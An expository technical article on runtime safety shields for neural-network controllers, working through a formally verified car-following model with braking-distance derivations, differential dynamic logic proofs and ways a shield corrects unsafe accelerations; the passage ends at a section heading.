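# Runtime safety shields for learned controllers, with verified car-following as the main case

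## What a runtime shield does and what car-following asks of it

A runtime safety shield is a small program that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. The shield checks each action the controller proposes against limits already proved safe, then either passes the action to the machine or replaces it with one within the limits. Engineers use shields when they cannot vouch for the controller on its own. Today that is usually a learned controller, a control program produced by training and typically a neural network. Aeronautical engineers call these devices run-time assurance or safety filters, while "shield" is the term in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

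In a control loop, sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, the controller computes an action, and the motors or brakes carry it out. The machine moves continuously but the controller runs only at intervals, so each action stays in force until the next measurement. The longest such interval is the cycle time T. With a T of half a second, a car at 30 metres per second may travel 15 metres before the controller can choose a new action. The intervals may be irregular and shorter than T, because the proofs require only an upper bound.

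The shield comes after the decision and before the action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a function that takes the current state and the desired action and returns the actual action. Its first objective is to keep the state within the safety constraints, and its second is to keep the actual action as close to the desired one as the first allows. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write much the same idea as a rule. If C(x) is the set of safe actions in state x, and a is the proposal, then

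shield(x, a) = a, if a is in C(x); otherwise some other action a′ from C(x).

The shield has intervened when its output differs from the proposal. The rule does not depend on how the controller chose the proposal, so the controller may be a network, an old program or a human pilot.

### Why check outputs when one could test or prove the network

A network can drive well through thousands of simulated hours and still make a bad decision in a situation the tests missed. The state of even a simple driving task consists of several real numbers, and tests cover only finitely many combinations of them. Most of these are ordinary, because a competent driver seldom gets into trouble. The simulator may also be unable to produce the situation in which the network fails. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) give this possibility as one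 reason to analyse networks mathematically. The failure rates at issue can also be very small. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation uses a threshold of about one event per billion flight hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to log.

The obvious alternative is to prove the network safe. Corsi and colleagues note that most methods for doing this either do not scale to large networks or do not cover safety over unlimited time, and that all of them need the network's parameters, which an outside supplier may not provide.

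Checking each output of a program is often much easier than verifying the program itself. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines pairing a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with bubble sort, which is slower but verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, a single pass shows whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even though nobody has verified the fast program.

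In control, unlike in sorting, there may be no way to tell at the moment of decision whether a command meets its full specification. But one can often compute whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after carrying it out. Sha therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without requiring proof that they are correct.

With a shield, engineers can prove safety by verifying a small component instead of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues observe that this proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. This saves a lot of work when a network is retrained every few weeks. They also caution that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. A bad controller would trigger the shield constantly, and the machine would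 spend its time in emergency manoeuvres. Verifying the network itself is still useful. Prebet and colleagues point out that a verified network can run without a monitor, and that some applications have no obvious safe action for a shield to substitute.

### A car that must stay at a positive position

Prebet and colleagues introduce the main concepts with an example they call "cartoonishly simplified". A car is at position p on a line. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds and sets the velocity v instantly. To be safe, the car must keep p positive, as if there were a wall at zero.

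Suppose that p is positive and the controller picks some v. After t seconds the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or more, there is no danger. If v is negative, the position falls steadily and is lowest at the end of the cycle, which comes after T seconds at the latest. So the car is certain to stay clear of the wall until the next decision exactly when

p + Tv > 0.

The instruction "choose any v for which p + Tv is positive" is a *control envelope*, which describes all the actions that are safe in each state without choosing among them. A proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays inside it, so Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as wide as one can prove safe.

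Solving the inequality for v gives v > −p/T. This is the *verified range* of v, the set of values for which the safety proof holds, and here it depends on the state. If T is half a second, the car may approach the wall at any speed below 20 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, below 2 when it is 1 metre away, and below 0.2 when it is 10 centimetres away.

An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. In this example it is p > 0, with T > 0 as a background condition. The car starts at a positive position by assumption. If its position is positive when a cycle begins and the controller picks a v from the envelope, its position is still positive when the cycle ends. By induction, the same is true after any number of such cycles, so the guarantee has no time limit. Many methods that compute which states a system can reach give an answer only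 for a fixed horizon.

The *fallback* is the action the shield uses when it rejects the proposed one. Here the fallback can be standing still, since v = 0 gives p + T·0 = p, which is positive whenever the invariant holds. A permitted fallback must always exist, because otherwise the car could reach a state where the envelope forbids every action, and the induction would fail.

Suppose a network now controls the car. It has learned to approach the wall briskly and slow down near it, but its output is sometimes wrong by 0.3 metres per second. At 10 metres from the wall, that error is harmless. At 10 centimetres, where the network ought to output −0.1, it outputs −0.4, so p + Tv is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, and the car would end the cycle 10 centimetres past the wall. A shield catches this with one multiplication and one addition. Verifying the network would require showing that its output satisfies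 the inequality for every positive p, which is a claim about infinitely many inputs and all the network's weights at once. Most modern network verifiers can handle the inequality in this example because it is linear. Realistic driving models lead to nonlinear conditions, which, according to Prebet and colleagues, the classical verifiers do not support.

In the toy case, the invariant is the same as the safety requirement because the car can stop instantly. A real car has momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It still meets the requirement because it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. An invariant for a real car must also exclude such states, so it has to be stricter than the safety requirement.

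### Where the idea comes from

The oldest line of work concerns upgrades to industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a promising process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production. The standard protection against faults was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. With this protection, upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, however good the upgrade is, while upgrading the majority causes the system to fail if the new version has a bug.

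Sha and colleagues' remedy, the Simplex architecture, does not require the programs to agree. A new program may do anything that keeps the plant within specified safe states, and a trusted safety unit can take over when it fails to do so. They demonstrated this with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, but according to the report they could only improve the control, never degrade it. Sha set out the principle again in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years.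 The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can stabilise.

The best-known rescue by a runtime shield also comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on board F-16s since the autumn of 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the pilot was the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the episode, report that the system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so a shield that intervenes too readily may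 end up giving no protection. The standards body ASTM published a first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017.

The word "shield" comes from computer science. In 2015, Bloem and co-workers proposed automatically generating a component from a formal specification to enforce safety properties on a running system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the proposal to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They write their specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". They compute the shield in advance by solving a game on a coarse, finite model of the world. The environment makes a move, the system responds, and the system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The shield forbids every action from which the environment could force a loss.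 If a car is heading towards a cliff, for example, the shield has to slow it long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. They use it both during and after training. Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for a different distinction, between shielding in training and shielding in deployment. Later work on shields, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), studies probabilistic guarantees. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with a certain probability.

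### The car-following task

Car-following is a natural first test for a runtime shield because the task is easy to state, the physics is elementary and the consequences of an error are plain. The controlled car, or ego car, follows another car, the leader, on a single straight lane and must not hit it. Prebet and colleagues studied this task with a neural network as the controller, for a case-study challenge of the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. Their network has three outputs, one each for braking, holding speed and accelerating. The controller chooses the action with the highest output, or the slower action if there is a tie.

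At each decision the controller has the ego car's speed v, the leader's speed u, and the gap g, which is the bumper-to-bumper distance in metres. In the toy case the controller chose v, but from here on v is measured and the controller chooses an acceleration. The proof also needs bounds on braking. The ego car can always achieve braking of b, and the hardest braking the leader can achieve is B. Both are positive numbers in metres per second squared, with B at least as large as b to allow for the leader having better brakes. The last quantity needed is the cycle time T.

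Car-following is harder than the toy case because the ego car controls its acceleration rather than its speed, so a bad decision takes time to undo, and because the wall is replaced by a moving car that someone else controls. In the model of Prebet and colleagues, the leader can change its acceleration at any moment, any number of times, while the ego car may have to wait up to T seconds to respond. The fallback is to brake at a rate of at least b. Whether braking will be enough depends on where each car would stop, and the next section uses that comparison to derive a limit on acceleration.

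### The parts of a guarantee

Every theorem behind a shield has the same form: a property holds if the system starts in certain states and the world behaves in a certain way. In the toy case, p always stays positive if it starts positive, the car moves at exactly the velocity the controller has set, and the controller runs at least every T seconds.

Prebet and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for an ego car behind a leader, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The starting states are those in which the cars are not touching and the ego car, braking at b, would stop short of where the leader would stop if it braked at B. The theorem excludes cars that begin too close because no controller can guarantee the safety of a car whose crash is already unavoidable. The assumptions are that there are two cars on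 one lane, neither reverses or exceeds a common top speed, their accelerations stay within fixed bounds, the ego car's brakes always deliver at least b, and its controller runs at least every T seconds. The property is that the gap never becomes negative, however long the trip.

The assumptions about the world are the part most likely to be wrong. Real systems generally deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. If rain reduces the ego car's braking below b, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that car. The property also covers only what its formula states. The gap can stay non-negative even if it shrinks to one centimetre or the car brakes violently, and in the toy case a controller that always outputs v = 0 satisfies the theorem although the car never moves.

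## How the safe limit on acceleration is derived and proved

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v comes to a stop after v/b seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres, which at 30 m/s with b = 5 m/s² makes 90 metres. The leader, travelling at u and braking as hard as it can, covers u²/(2B) metres. If both cars begin to brake now, the ego car stops short of the leader exactly when

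g > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

If the leader brakes from 25 m/s at B = 8 m/s², it stops after 39.1 metres, so the gap must exceed 50.9 metres. This braking condition is necessary, but it is sufficient only if the controller brakes at once. Any other decision stays in force for up to T seconds and uses up some of the gap.

### What a cycle without full braking costs

Suppose the controller picks an acceleration a, holds it for the full T seconds, and the car is still moving at the end. In the worst case the leader has been braking at B all along and the ego car starts to brake only now. By then it has covered vT + aT²/2 metres and reached a speed of v + aT, from which it needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) metres to stop. Since (v + aT)² equals v² + 2a(vT + aT²/2), the two distances add up to v²/(2b) plus a correction, and the condition becomes

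g > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT).

The first bracket of the correction is the extra gap needed per metre travelled, and the second is the distance the car covers during the cycle. A coasting car needs one extra metre of gap for every metre it travels. A car accelerating at 3 m/s² needs 1.6 metres, because it also gains speed that it will have to lose later. A car braking at exactly b needs no extra gap. For the two cars above and a T of one second, the thresholds are as follows.

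| Acceleration for one second | Distance covered | Cost per metre | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² (braking at b) | 27.5 m | 0 | 50.9 m |
| −2 m/s² | 29 m | 0.6 | 68.3 m |
| 0 (coasting) | 30 m | 1 | 80.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1.6 | 101.3 m |

A controller with three fixed actions needs only three such thresholds. For a controller that may output any acceleration, one solves the inequality for a. Let D = g + u²/(2B), the distance from the ego car's front bumper to the place where the leader's rear bumper would come to rest. The speed at the end of the cycle must then stay below

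w = ½(√(b²T² + 8bD − 4bvT) − bT),

and the acceleration must stay below (w − v)/T. At a gap of 90 metres the limit is about 1.37 m/s². At 60 metres it is −3.40, so the car must brake at more than 3.4 m/s², and as the gap approaches 50.9 metres the limit approaches −5. This is the verified range of the acceleration. It narrows continuously as the cars draw together, until only guaranteed braking is left.

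The formula fails if the car stops before the cycle is over. Suppose T is one second and a car moving at 1 m/s brakes at 2 m/s². It stops after half a second, having covered 25 centimetres. The formula continues the motion to the end of the second, when the car would be back where it began and moving backwards at 1 m/s. It therefore requires only 10 centimetres of stopping distance, less than the 25 centimetres the car travels. When v + aT is negative, the right condition is g > v²/(2|a|) − u²/(2B), with the car's actual braking rate |a| in place of b.

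A controller may also brake harder than b, perhaps because the road is dry. The car might not be able to brake that hard in the next cycle, so the proof can rely only on b, and the original braking condition applies. Prebet and colleagues join the three cases with "or", add the requirement that the cars are not already in contact, and use the result as their controller's test.

Much of the 50.9 metres comes from the difference in braking between the two cars. If the ego car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 17.2 metres. A shorter cycle lowers the other thresholds. With a T of 0.1 seconds, the car may coast at any gap above 53.9 metres and accelerate at 3 m/s² above 55.8 metres.

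Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving, uses the same arithmetic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) defines the RSS distance as the smallest at which the rear car can avoid a crash by braking at a comfortable rate while the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can during the delay before it starts braking. *Vision Zero* (2019) treats this sequence of accelerating and then braking to a stop as one of many "braking profiles" and defines a safe distance for any pair of profiles.

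If the ego car's maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², its RSS distance is 101.3 metres (last row of the table). The test of Prebet and colleagues uses the acceleration the controller has chosen instead of the maximum, so it allows the car to coast at 85 metres. A shield built on this test therefore intervenes less often than one built on the RSS distance.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the RSS safe distance cannot be made smaller. If the cars start any closer than this distance, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. The distance is still conservative in ordinary traffic, where leaders seldom brake at their limit just as the follower accelerates. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the conservatism mainly to the reaction time and the cautious assumptions about braking.

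### Why B must be at least b

Two cars can collide while braking even if their calculated stopping positions leave a gap between them. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s, two metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s. The ego car brakes at b = 10 m/s², but the leader can brake at only B = 4 m/s². The ego car needs 45 metres to stop and the leader needs 50, so the calculated stopping positions put the ego car 7 metres behind the leader. But t seconds after both cars start braking, the gap is 2 − 10t + 3t² metres, which reaches zero after 0.21 seconds, when the ego car is still travelling at almost 28 m/s.

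While both cars brake, the closing speed v − u changes at the rate B − b. If B is at least b, the closing speed never falls, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the ego car stops. The smallest gap is then at the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough. In the example, B is less than b, and the closing speed falls from 10 m/s to zero within 1.67 seconds. The gap would shrink and then recover, so checking only the start and end would miss the smallest gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) proves the RSS distance by hand in four cases and calls the assumption that the leader can brake harder "crucial" for those cases to be exhaustive.

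A second bound makes the assumption unnecessary. *ScenePilot* gives the exact boundary for two braking cars as the larger of two lower bounds. The first compares stopping distances, and the second comes from the moment when the speeds are equal. In the example, the second bound requires a gap of (v − u)²/(2(b − B)), or 8.3 metres.

For a shield, it is simpler to keep B at least as large as b. B is an upper bound on how hard leaders can brake, so setting it too high is always safe. If the designer sets B to 10 in the example, the braking condition requires a gap of 25 metres, three times the distance needed behind this leader. Cars with good brakes would therefore keep a longer gap than necessary when following lorries.

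### Hybrid programs and the box

The argument so far covers a leader that brakes at B and an ego car that changes its acceleration once. On the road, the leader may do anything, and the controller makes decisions repeatedly. To prove safety for all such drives, Prebet and colleagues use differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that combine computation with physical motion. These programs, called hybrid programs, have seven constructs.

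| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | x takes the value of e |
| `x := *` | x takes any real value |
| `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true and aborts if Q is false |
| `x' = e & Q` | x changes at the rate e for some length of time, during which Q stays true |
| `α ; β` | α runs, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs |
| `α*` | α runs any number of times, including zero |

An ordinary program does one thing in each state, whereas a hybrid program can have many possible runs. The symbol ∪ stands for a nondeterministic choice, meaning that either branch may run and the program gives no rule or probability for which. This suits a safety proof because, as Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS*, a proof may not ignore a disturbance with a 5% probability, since it might still happen at some point in a long drive.

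The car from the first section, which must stay at a positive position p, becomes

`( v := * ; ?(p + Tv > 0) ; t := 0 ; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T} )*`

Here the controller picks any velocity v, but only runs that pass the test continue. The clock t starts at zero, and the car moves at v for at most T seconds. The star repeats this cycle any number of times.

For a program α and a condition φ, the box formula [α]φ is true in a state when φ holds after every run of α that begins there. Its counterpart ⟨α⟩φ is true when φ holds after at least one run, and *Slow Down, Move Over* uses it to show that a collision is possible. For the toy car, the theorem is T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [program] p > 0, where ∧ means "and". The motion may end at any moment before the clock reaches T, so "after every run" includes every state in the middle of a cycle. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Zonotopes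 to Proof Certificates* that safety proved this way holds continuously, not just when the controller runs.

The safety claim covers only runs that pass every test, so a modeller who puts too strict a test on the environment can "prove" a system safe by excluding its dangerous runs. In the extreme case, a program whose test is always false has no completed runs, and the box formula holds for any condition. A test on the controller does not cause this problem if the real controller obeys it, which the shield is meant to ensure.

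Fulton and Platzer give an example that lies between the toy example and car-following. A car approaches a fixed obstacle, and its controller chooses between accelerating and braking, written `accel ∪ brake`. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the obstacle is farther away than the sum of the same two distances as above, the distance the car travels in one cycle and the distance it then needs to stop. A disturbance then adds an unknown amount, within fixed bounds, to the acceleration or braking the controller has set, so the test has to assume that the disturbance strengthens acceleration and weakens braking. With the figures used here, a car at 30 m/s could accelerate at 3 m/s² for a second if the obstacle were more than 140.4 metres away. A disturbance of up to 1 m/s² raises that distance to 176.5 metres.

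### The model and Theorem 1

The car-following model of Prebet and colleagues is a loop with four parts:

`( ctrl_o ; (ctrl_e ∪ ?t < t_e + T) ; accelCorr ; dyn )*`

The subscript e marks the ego car and o the other car, here the leader. The leader's controller, ctrl_o, is the line `a_o := * ; ?(−B ≤ a_o ≤ A)`, where A is the maximum acceleration of either car. The leader can choose a new acceleration at any moment, because each pass through the loop can be arbitrarily short. In an earlier dL model, from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), the leader drove at a constant speed.

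The ego controller, ctrl_e, first picks any acceleration the car can achieve. If that acceleration fails the three-case test, the controller replaces it with some braking rate of at least b. It then records the current time as t_e. The unrestricted first choice can represent any learned controller, and the test and replacement are the shield.

The branch `?t < t_e + T` lets the program skip the ego controller only if less than T seconds have passed since it last ran. Once T seconds have passed, the test fails and the controller must run. The model therefore allows irregular control cycles.

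The last two parts describe the physics. In dyn, each car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, and its speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration. The domain keeps both speeds between zero and a common top speed V. The program accelCorr sets a car's acceleration to zero when it has braked to a standstill or reached V. Without it, a stationary car with its brakes on would have no permitted motion, because its speed would have to drop below zero. The run would end there, and the theorem would not cover any later time.

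Prebet and colleagues write their theorem with positions and a car length. In terms of the gap, the part of Theorem 1 that concerns a leader is

ctx ∧ g ≥ 0 ∧ g > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) ∧ t_e = t − T → [model] g ≥ 0.

ctx stands for the assumptions on the constants, including that B is at least b, and the starting bounds on speeds and accelerations. The next two terms are the starting conditions from the first section, that the cars don't overlap and that there is enough room to brake. The last term, t_e = t − T, means that a full cycle has passed since the controller last ran, so the controller must act first. The part after the arrow is the guarantee that the gap is never negative. T, b, B and V stand for arbitrary numbers, so one proof covers every car and every cycle time that fit the assumptions.

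### How an invariant covers trips of any length

A box around a loop covers infinitely many runs, with no limit on their length, so the proof uses induction with an invariant, J, as in the toy case. Here J is no longer the same as the safety requirement, so the proof must also show that J implies a gap of zero or more.

For the cars, J grows out of the margin m = g + u²/(2B) − v²/(2b), which is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a stop from now on. The braking condition is simply m > 0. Differentiating with respect to time, with a_o for the leader's acceleration and a for the ego car's, gives

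m′ = u(1 + a_o/B) − v(1 + a/b).

The leader cannot brake harder than B, so the first term is never negative and the leader cannot reduce the margin. The first term is zero when the leader brakes at B. If the ego car brakes at b or harder, its own term does not reduce the margin either. The fallback therefore works from every state with a positive margin.

If the ego car does anything gentler, the margin can shrink by 1 + a/b metres for each metre travelled, the rate shown in the table above. The controller's test has already checked that the margin is large enough for the whole cycle.

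A positive margin also rules out a collision. Suppose the gap has just reached zero. Since m > 0, u²/B is greater than v²/b, and because B is at least b, u must be greater than v. The leader is therefore pulling away, so the gap cannot become negative. This step would fail if B were smaller than b, as it did for the two cars that started two metres apart.

The condition m > 0 is too weak to serve as J, because a pass through the loop can end in the middle of a cycle. A car half a second into a one-second acceleration needs enough margin for the remaining half second. Prebet and colleagues therefore obtain J by replacing T in the controller's test with T + t_e − t, the time left until the controller must run again. At the start of a cycle, J is the same as the controller's test, and at the end it is the braking condition.

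For example, suppose the ego car starts 102 metres behind the leader and accelerates at 3 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The ego car needs a gap of 101.34 metres to do this safely, so it has 66 centimetres to spare. That margin stays the same after half a second, when the gap is 98.12 metres and the car needs 97.46, and after a full second, when the gap is 91.50 metres and the car needs 90.84. The ego car is then travelling at 33 m/s and has to brake at close to 5 m/s² for as long as the leader keeps braking this hard. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops 66 centimetres behind the leader. If the leader had kept its speed during that first second, the ego car would have had 25 metres more to spare.

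### What the computer checks

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover. The user supplies the invariant and guides the proof, and KeYmaera X checks each step. Its rules break a formula into smaller ones by following the structure of the hybrid program. For instance, a claim about `α ∪ β` becomes two claims, one about α and one about β, and both must hold. This leaves only arithmetic over the real numbers, which KeYmaera X handles by quantifier elimination. According to *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), it uses the Wolfram Engine for this step. That paper models a vehicle following waypoints under the driving software Autoware, again as a controller and a plant inside a loop.

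Users can automate routine stretches of a proof with small programs called tactics. A faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because a small kernel checks every proof step, but users still have to trust the kernel and the arithmetic procedure. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) describes a plan to add new proof rules to KeYmaera X as tactics.

The proof for a car behind a leader takes 21,068 kernel steps. It ran in 14.7 seconds, more than half of them spent on quantifier elimination. The lemma that the motion preserves the invariant took another 21.4 seconds. LS-Lab (2025) published the complete files, so others can rerun the proof.

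Finding the invariant is the hard part, and it cannot be fully automated because, as Fulton and Platzer note, no algorithm can decide every formula of this form. But *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) shows that a dL proof of safety exists whenever the loop invariant is robust, which means roughly that small perturbations do not break it.

### Guarantees with a fixed horizon

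The main alternative for a neural network in a control loop is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats the computation from the new set. Computing the exact sets is generally infeasible for a network, so, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If none of these larger sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the tool has computed.

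*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) analyses a standard cruise-control benchmark over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, or five seconds of driving. The ego car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the leader at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with their positions 79 to 100 metres apart. That distance must stay above 10 metres plus what the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds, for a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s. The leader's braking command is a single fixed value. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with a leader that brakes abruptly.

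Teuber and colleagues object that such guarantees cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, while the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Running the analysis for longer does not necessarily help, because the sets contain some states that the real system never reaches. These extra states can accumulate with each step until the sets include an unsafe state, even though the controller is safe. A failed analysis therefore does not show whether the controller is unsafe or the sets were too coarse.

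The advantages of reachability analysis are that it works on the actual network, needs no invariant from the user and runs automatically. It also does not have to stop at a fixed horizon. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call a controller certified safe to horizon H if none of the sets computed for the first H steps contains an unsafe state. They count the horizon as infinite if the set after some step also lies inside the set before it. The system cannot reach any new states from then on, so the computed set is an invariant. The relevant distinction is therefore whether an invariant has been found, and dL is only one way to prove that one has.

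Hellwig and colleagues combine numerical tools with KeYmaera X. Numerical tools can compute large invariant sets quickly, but they work with rounded numbers and nobody has verified their code. KeYmaera X is rigorous, but its arithmetic procedure scales poorly with the number of variables. In their method, a reachability tool computes a candidate set, and KeYmaera X checks that the system stays safe throughout a single cycle and that, at the end of the cycle, some permitted action will keep it in the set. It follows by induction that a system that starts in the set stays safe over any number of cycles. Car-following doesn't require the numerical step because it has few variables and its equations can be solved by hand.

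### The condition for a car behind

The second half of Theorem 1 covers the case in which the ego car is in front and the other car follows it. The follower may accelerate as hard as it can, up to the top speed V, and the model does not require it to brake, so the ego car can avoid a collision only by speeding up. Let α be the acceleration the ego car can always achieve, and let A ≥ α be the follower's maximum acceleration.

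Prebet and colleagues reduce this to the first case by describing the road from a vehicle that travels steadily at V. Seen from there, both cars drift backwards, and each comes to a standstill when it reaches top speed. The ego car loses (V − v)²/(2α) metres against the moving observer before that happens. The follower, at speed w, loses (V − w)²/(2A). Both losses must leave some space between the cars, so the rear gap h has to satisfy

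h > (V − v)²/(2α) − (V − w)²/(2A).

In words, the ego car would still be ahead if both cars accelerated to top speed from now on, the ego car at its guaranteed minimum rate and the follower at its maximum. For example, if the top speed is 40 m/s, the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s and can always accelerate at 2 m/s², and the follower is travelling at 35 m/s and can accelerate at 4 m/s², the rear gap must exceed 21.9 metres.

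As before, a cycle spent on anything else costs extra distance. If the ego car holds acceleration a for T seconds and has not reached V by then, one adds

(1 − a/α)((V − v)T − aT²/2).

In the example, the threshold rises to 31.9 metres with the car keeping its speed for one second, and to 65.6 metres with braking at 5 m/s². If the car would reach V within the cycle, its actual acceleration a replaces α in the first formula. If it accelerates harder than α, the proof again relies only on α.

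A car's fallback is thus to accelerate at α or more if it has a follower, and to brake at b or more if it has a leader. Theorem 1 treats the two situations separately, with only one other car on the road in each case, so the two fallbacks never apply at once.

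## How a shield changes an unsafe output

A shield can replace a rejected action with any action in the verified range. The safety guarantee holds whichever action it chooses, but the choice affects how smoothly the car drives and what the network can learn from its errors.

### Clipping to a limit that moves with the state

Clipping replaces a value outside an interval with the nearest end of the interval:

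safe a = min(max(a, lower), upper).

The shield needs the proposed acceleration and two limits, which it recomputes from the state in every cycle. Suppose again that the ego car is travelling at v = 30 m/s behind a leader at u = 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 1 second. At a gap of 85 metres, the formula from the previous section gives an upper limit of about 0.62 m/s². A network output of 2 m/s² would need a gap of 94.3 metres, so the shield cuts it to 0.62. Outputs of 0.4 or −3 pass unchanged. Braking harder is always allowed behind a leader, so the lower limit is the hardest braking the car can manage.

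The program must round the upper limit down, because the exact limit is slightly below 0.62 and an acceleration of exactly 0.62 would need 6 millimetres more than the 85 metres available. The limit it uses should also be slightly below the exact value, because the condition in the proof is a strict inequality.

If the leader holds its speed and the network keeps outputting 2 m/s², the limit over the next three cycles is −0.86, −0.75 and −0.64 m/s². The ego car brakes gently until it matches the leader's speed at a gap of about 48 metres. If the leader instead brakes at 8 m/s² during the first second, the next limit is −5 m/s², which leaves only guaranteed braking.

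A fixed interval of allowed accelerations cannot keep the car both safe and moving. The interval from −5 to 3 m/s², which may match what the brakes and motor can deliver, contains accelerations that lead to a crash. For example, it allows the ego car to accelerate at 3 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres. If the leader starts braking at 8 m/s² at that moment and the ego car brakes at 5 m/s² one second later, the ego car hits the stationary leader at about 20 m/s. Lowering the upper limit does not help, because any constant limit above −5 m/s² is too high at some gap just longer than the braking condition requires. The only safe constant limit is −5 m/s², which makes the car brake constantly and soon stop.

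*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) uses state-dependent clipping for a virtual driver trained on a simulated three-lane motorway. In the baseline, the network outputs a change in speed and a change in sideways position, which lower-level controllers carry out. The shield clips both changes, using bounds from an earlier paper by De Cooman and co-workers. These bounds come from a braking criterion, which requires both the present gap and the gap that would remain after both cars braked to a stop to exceed a minimum safe distance.

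This criterion assumes the same braking rate for both cars. If that rate is 5 m/s², the two cars above need 27.5 metres plus the minimum distance. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², they need 50.9 metres, so the minimum distance would have to cover the other 23 metres or so.

### Switching to a fallback

A shield can also discard the proposal and use its fallback, as in the model of Prebet and colleagues. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) start with a verified controller and an invariant that proves it safe. A worst-case model of the environment gives the set of states that could follow the network's action. If all of them lie in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the verified controller acts.

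This method needs only a yes-or-no test and one trusted controller. It does not require solving an inequality for the limits on safe actions, which may be impossible when an action consists of several numbers or the dynamics are complicated. Because it does not need these limits, it also suits networks whose outputs have no natural order, such as a choice between manoeuvres.

The drawback is that the size of the correction does not depend on the size of the error. At the gap of 85 metres, the shield passes an output of 0.61 but replaces an output of 0.63 with braking at 5 m/s². Suppose the network keeps outputting 2 m/s² behind a leader moving at constant speed. The shield brakes the car from 30 to 25 m/s in the first second. The next two outputs pass the test, and the car accelerates to 29 m/s. The one after that fails, and the car brakes hard again. With clipping, the car never brakes harder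 than 0.86 m/s² in the same scenario.

### Taking the best action that is allowed

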